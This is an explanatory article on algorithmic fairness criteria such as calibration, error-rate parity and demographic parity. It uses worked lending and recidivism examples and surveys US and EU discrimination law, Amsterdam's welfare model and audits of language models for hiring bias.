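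Reich prefers better predictions, which she calls "affirmative information". Suppose the bank in the threshold example collects more data on the 800 people in group 1 with a 15% chance of repaying, and finds that 100 of them have a 90% chance and the other 700 about 4%. With the same 50% threshold, the bank now approves 270 of the group's 300 good borrowers, so the TPR is 90% in both groups. The FPRs still differ, at 4% in group 1 and 15% in group 0, but Reich sees little need to equalise the approval chances of people who will default.

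*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) also supports improving accuracy. It measures how far a classifier departs from applying a single threshold to people's true chances of, for example, repaying a loan. It proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart from this rule less. An inaccurate classifier must depart from it to some degree. An untrained classifier that satisfies error-rate parity may therefore treat people with the same chance of repaying very differently.

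### Coins of known bias

The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the argument further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair but violates almost every fairness criterion, even though the groups' base rates are equal.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if that score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

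Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, room A has 9 + 1 = 10 heads and room B has 6 + 4 = 10, so the base rate is 50% in both.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
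| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of false positive to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Overall error | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor satisfies only calibration, because a coin labelled 0.6 lands heads 60% of the time in either room. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria is necessary for a predictor to be fair.

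He argues that his conclusion does not depend on the example of coins. If we assign the people scored by any calibrated predictor of loan defaults or crime to two rooms at random, its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

Hedden limits his claim by accepting that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates, unlike the two rooms, probably have similar distributions of risk. A large gap in error rates between such groups would therefore be more suspicious than it is in the coin example.

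### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that most predictions about people are morally troubling because they rely on data about other people, a feature Hedden's example leaves out. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often they commit crimes, so it uses the records of others who resemble the defendant.

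Viganò and colleagues distinguish individual-based probabilities from group-based ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 people aged 50 die of cancer within ten years, a model using group-based probabilities may assign a 5% risk to every similar person, although their actual prospects differ. They argue that such predictions conflict with a person's right to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh this right, but a practice that overrides it may have to meet further conditions to be fair, such as limits on who bears the harm of mistakes. An example with individual-based probabilities cannot show that group-based predictions need not meet those conditions.

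The distinction is real, but Hedden's second example already seems to answer the objection. A calibrated predictor of crime learns from other people's records, and random assignment to rooms still wrongs nobody. However, the example's groups don't matter the way race does. Unlike race, a randomly chosen room doesn't affect how police and lenders treat people or influence the features that go into a prediction.

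The coin labels also contain everything that anyone could know about the next toss. A lender, by contrast, chooses what information to collect, and may be to blame if it collects enough to judge one group's applicants well but not the other's. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can arise without any fault, but not that they did so in a particular case.

Other replies focus on how people use predictions. Hedden is mainly concerned with predictors, and allows that decisions based on a fair predictor may still be unfair. Beigang, in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (2022), recommends treating the fairness of predictions and the fairness of decisions as separate problems, because prediction and decision-making have different aims. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), argue that predictive models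 must meet their own standards of justice, beyond both accuracy and the fairness of the decisions that follow. David Gray Grant defends error-rate parity more directly in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), and argues that fair procedures require a revised version of equalised odds.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

All these arguments depend on the labels being correct. ProPublica counted arrests because it could not count crimes, and arrests also depend on whom the police watch and whom they let go. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias. They note that police in the United States arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, especially minor ones such as drug use.

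Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group 0 and only 40% in group 1. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, whether or not the police catch them. It also flags 130 of the 500 people in group 0 who do not reoffend, and 40 of the 500 in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with an arrest: flagged / total | 320 / 400 | 160 / 200 |
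| Reoffenders without an arrest: flagged / total | 80 / 100 | 240 / 300 |
| Law-abiding people: flagged / total | 130 / 500 | 40 / 500 |
| TPR measured by arrests | 80% | 80% |
| FPR measured by arrests | 35% | 35% |
| True TPR | 80% | 80% |
| True FPR | 26% | 8% |

The tool flags law-abiding people more than three times as often in group 0 as in group 1, but an auditor with only arrest records would find perfect equalised odds. Those records count undetected reoffenders as law-abiding. Group 1 has more of them, and the tool correctly flags most of them, so these correct predictions are counted as false positives and raise group 1's measured FPR to match group 0's.

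The same bias can make a fair tool look unfair. If the tool flagged 20% of law-abiding people in both groups, the measured false positive rates would be 30% in group 0 and 42.5% in group 1. The auditor would conclude that the tool was mistreating the group the police watch less closely. If Broward police missed more white reoffenders than Black ones, the true gap in COMPAS's false positive rates could be wider than ProPublica reported.

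One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers consider less dependent on policing decisions. In medicine, a better label is sometimes available. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compared doctors' diagnoses of diabetes with blood tests given to everyone in a survey. A model trained only on the diagnoses underestimated the risk for all groups, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Giving the model each patient's race did not fix this, because the model learned to predict who gets a diagnosis rather than who has the disease.

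### When outcomes are missing

A lender's labels may be accurate but cover only the people who got loans. Suppose a bank tests a new classifier on its past borrowers. Its loan officers had approved 500 of the 600 applicants in group 0 who would repay, but only 100 of the 300 in group 1. The new classifier approves 90% of the borrowers who repaid in each group, so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity.

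The good borrowers whom the officers refused have weaker files, and the new classifier would approve only half of them. Including them, it approves 450 + 50 = 500 of the 600 good borrowers in group 0 and 90 + 100 = 190 of the 300 in group 1. The true TPR is therefore 83% in group 0 and 63% in group 1. The test missed this 20-point gap because it left out the good borrowers who had been refused loans.

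Courts face the same difficulty with defendants they detain, since nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. A larger sample of past borrowers or released defendants would not help, because it would still leave out the people who were refused loans or detained.

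## Which criterion laws and deployed systems apply

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe usually starts from selection rates, which an employer can calculate before seeing how anyone performs. A gap in selection rates rarely decides a case, because the employer can respond that its test predicts job performance. Since 2025 the United States government has largely stopped bringing cases based on such gaps, but private plaintiffs can still bring them, and state laws still allow them.

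### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure disadvantages the group.

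The rule is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, with a tolerance. Exact parity gives a ratio of 1, and any ratio below 0.8 fails. The rule covers hiring and promotion rather than lending, but the arithmetic is the same, so the lending example shows how it works.

| Classifier | Selection rates | Ratio | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 60% / 30% | 0.50 | 0% / 0% |
| Trained classifier | 58% / 34% | 0.59 | 10% / 10% |
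| Untrained, with TPR of 58% and FPR of 46% | 53.2% / 49.6% | 0.93 | 44% / 45% |
| Untrained, approves only northerners | 80% / 20% | 0.25 | 44% / 38% |
| Most accurate with demographic parity | 44% / 44% | 1.00 | 18% / 17% |
| Approves everyone | 100% / 100% | 1.00 | 40% / 70% |

The trained classifier fails, and one of the untrained classifiers passes although it is wrong more than four times as often. Random weights don't guarantee a pass, since the untrained classifier that approves only northerners has the lowest ratio in the table.

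If the bank kept group 0's approvals unchanged, it would need to approve 464 people in group 1 to reach a ratio of 0.8, which is 124 more than now. With the bell-curve scores used earlier, lowering group 1's threshold would add about 21 people who would repay and 103 who would default.

The ratio of two groups' selection rates and the difference between them can give opposite impressions. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, describe the rule as a limit on the ratio but use the difference in their experiments. A firm that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.5 but a difference of only 1 percentage point. A firm that hires 99% and 96% has a ratio of 0.97, yet it rejects the second group four times as often as the first. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If a firm hires three of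 ten men and two of ten women, its ratio is 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

### What a low ratio proves

A low ratio does not by itself establish illegal discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a worker can sue over a neutral practice that harms one group more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and a claim that reaches trial has three steps:

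1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Court refused to infer discrimination from the racial make-up of the workforce alone and required the workers to identify which hiring practice caused the imbalance.

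Accuracy matters at the second step. NWLC (2026), a women's legal advocacy group, gives the example of an employer showing that its test predicts who will perform well. Such evidence shows that the test works, but not that it makes mistakes equally often in each group. The trained classifier would have a strong defence despite its ratio of 0.59, while the classifier that approves only northerners would have almost none. The untrained classifier, with a ratio of 0.93, would probably never need a defence, because an employer has to justify a practice only after someone has shown that it causes a disparity.

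The third step has become more important for machine learning because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that a model without access to group membership can sometimes be the less discriminatory alternative. They prove that when a model uses group membership, even calibrated predictions can produce a parity gap wider than the difference in base rates.

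In the lending example, if the bank uses both the score and the group, and approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it selects 61% of group 0 and 29% of group 1. If it uses only the score, its most accurate threshold selects 57% and 33%.

| | Uses score and group | Uses score only |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 32 points | 24 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy, with groups of equal size | 90.7% | 90.1% |

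Giving up 0.6 points of accuracy narrows the gap by a quarter, but the ratio still fails the four-fifths rule. Höltgen and Oliver similarly conclude that leaving the protected attribute out of a real model that assigned unemployed people to job training would have made the results fairer without making the model less effective. Austrian officials had defended using gender in such an algorithm by arguing that its predictions reflected people's actual chances of finding work.

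Setting a separate threshold for each group is usually the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American law therefore prohibits the most direct way to equalise selection rates, even though it treats unequal rates as a reason for suspicion.

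### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate-impact liability where it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination from unequal outcomes, as the Justice Department quotes it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory.

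The legal argument followed in June 2026 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). This office advises the executive branch on the law. It concluded that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect intentional discrimination, and it reinterprets each of the three steps:

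- Workers must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity.
- Employers need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- Workers must provide specific evidence that an available alternative would be equally effective and cause less disparity.

The office's main worry is that employers will choose people by race to avoid lawsuits. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

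This resembles the objection that demographic parity forces a bank to ignore real differences between applicants. It has some merit against a rule that treats 0.8 as a quota, but less against the three-step test, which lets an employer keep an exam that predicts performance, whatever its ratio of selection rates. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, emphasizes whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, and warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot explain.

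The new reading would change the outcomes of the examples. The office presumes that selection procedures are job-related and would impose liability only for irrational or arbitrary ones. A tool with random weights is arbitrary, so an employer that used one to select only northerners might still lose. By contrast, a worker who proposed the bank's score-only model as an alternative would have to argue that 90.1% and 90.7% accuracy are equally effective.

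The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue an employer over a tool that federal officials would ignore. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

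Other agencies have followed. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and the Education Department stopped treating unintentional disparities in school policies as discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August. The Department of Labor's final rule, *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, took effect on October 26 and repealed the version of the four-fifths rule that applied to federal contractors.

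The EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines has lasted longer. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final repeal in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, and no final rule had been reported by early December. The EEOC applied the Guidelines to AI hiring tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023) but removed that document from its website in January 2025.

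### What New York City makes employers publish

State and local rules now matter more. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against a protected group, even unintentionally. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires public disclosure instead. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and post a summary of the results.

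The summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the categories, the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule. Reporting the combinations would expose a tool that approves half of each race and half of each sex but refuses every Black woman. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require error rates.

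Many tools produce a score rather than a yes or no. For these, the auditor reports the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The disparity at the median can differ from the disparity in the employer's decisions. With the bell-curve scores from the lending example, 62% of group 0 and 38% of group 1 are above the median, a ratio of 0.62. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.50, so the published figure would understate the disparity that applicants experience.

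In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

### European law and the choice of metric

European Union law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, so courts decide case by case how large a disparity must be to count as a particular disadvantage.

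The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The Act does not name a fairness metric, so developers can test for demographic parity, equalised odds or something else. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for these uses and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws regulate. The older ban on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime.

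Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that European law nevertheless points towards "bias transforming" metrics, such as demographic parity. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Equalised odds and equal opportunity both have this property, which is why Räz called equalised odds "conservative". Bias transforming metrics lack it, so whoever uses one has to decide which existing inequalities the system may carry forward.

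Wachter and her colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing the disadvantages that groups already face rather than merely stopping decision-makers from adding new ones. If past inequality shaped the labels, a bias-preserving metric uses that inequality as its neutral starting point. They want anyone who uses such a metric in these circumstances to justify it, though they don't conclude that these metrics are always illegal.

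They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. In the lending example, group 1 makes up 61% of the people the bank refuses and 37% of those it approves, a disparity of 24 points. An auditor then repeats the comparison within sets of applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income, and averages the results, giving larger sets more weight. The result depends on which characteristics count as legitimate, which is for courts and regulators to decide.

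The argument shows that a developer cannot treat equalised odds as proof of compliance. It is a weaker case for requiring parity, because the law lets an employer justify a disparity, and accurately predicting a legitimate outcome is an obvious justification to offer. European law also limits the remedies. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. A lender or employer that sets a lower threshold for one sex could face a similar challenge.

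### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a system meant to flag welfare applications for investigation of possible fraud or error. Guo, Geiger and Braun tell its history in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

A positive prediction here harms the applicant, who faces an intrusive investigation. The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so it compared groups by false positives rather than by how many people the model flagged. The model could therefore flag one group more often if that group's applications contained more problems.

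Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on the results of past investigations. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, even though it had no direct information about their background.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. In the standard form of this technique, each training example gets a weight that removes the link between group and label. In the lending example, a good borrower would get a weight of 0.75 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, while a defaulter would get 1.375 in group 0 and 0.79 in group 1. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 45%, so a model trained on them is less likely to use group membership, or anything that reveals it, to predict repayment. Because reweighting equalises base rates, it works most directly on selection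 rates. Any improvement in false positives is a side effect that developers have to check.

In Amsterdam's tests, the reweighted model was much less biased. When the city tried it on new applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project.

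The reversal may have come partly from the training data, which covered only people officials had previously chosen to investigate, much as a bank's records cover only the people it approved. Demographic parity alone would not have revealed the problem, but the city could measure false positives only by investigating people, and it was trying to reduce the burden of those investigations.

### Audits of language models

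Employers have also begun to screen applicants with general-purpose language models, which were not trained on the employers' own hiring records. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random so that each résumé's apparent race and gender were unrelated to its contents.

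The models gave somewhat higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to Black men. If an employer hired everyone above a cutoff score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models have since been superseded, so the differences may not be the same size in current models.

The candidates were fictional, so there was no record of who would have done the job well, and the audit could compare selection rates but not true or false positive rates. Because names were assigned at random, every group had the same mix of qualifications and only the name could cause a gap. This makes the comparison more informative than it would be for real applicants. It also means the results cannot predict a real employer's impact ratio, which also depends on how experience and education differ between the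 groups that apply.

Whether a gap of this size would matter under the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. A three-point gap gives a ratio of 0.94 if the employer accepts 50% of one group and 47% of another, but a ratio of 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold, if it accepts 10% and 7%.

In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues also chose demographic parity because they could measure it without labels. They gave language models written descriptions of people from census and credit data and asked for predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one example, the model predicted a high income for 23% of women and 35% of men, a ratio of 0.66.

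In one of Cherepanova and colleagues' methods, a language model rewrites its own instructions over 100 rounds to improve them. In each round, it receives earlier instructions with the accuracy and selection rates they produced, then writes a new one. Another method prompts the model to find people close to the decision boundary and reverse its predictions for them until the selection rates match. Both methods brought the models closer to parity while keeping overall performance high. Because the datasets also contain the true labels, the researchers could report equalised odds too.
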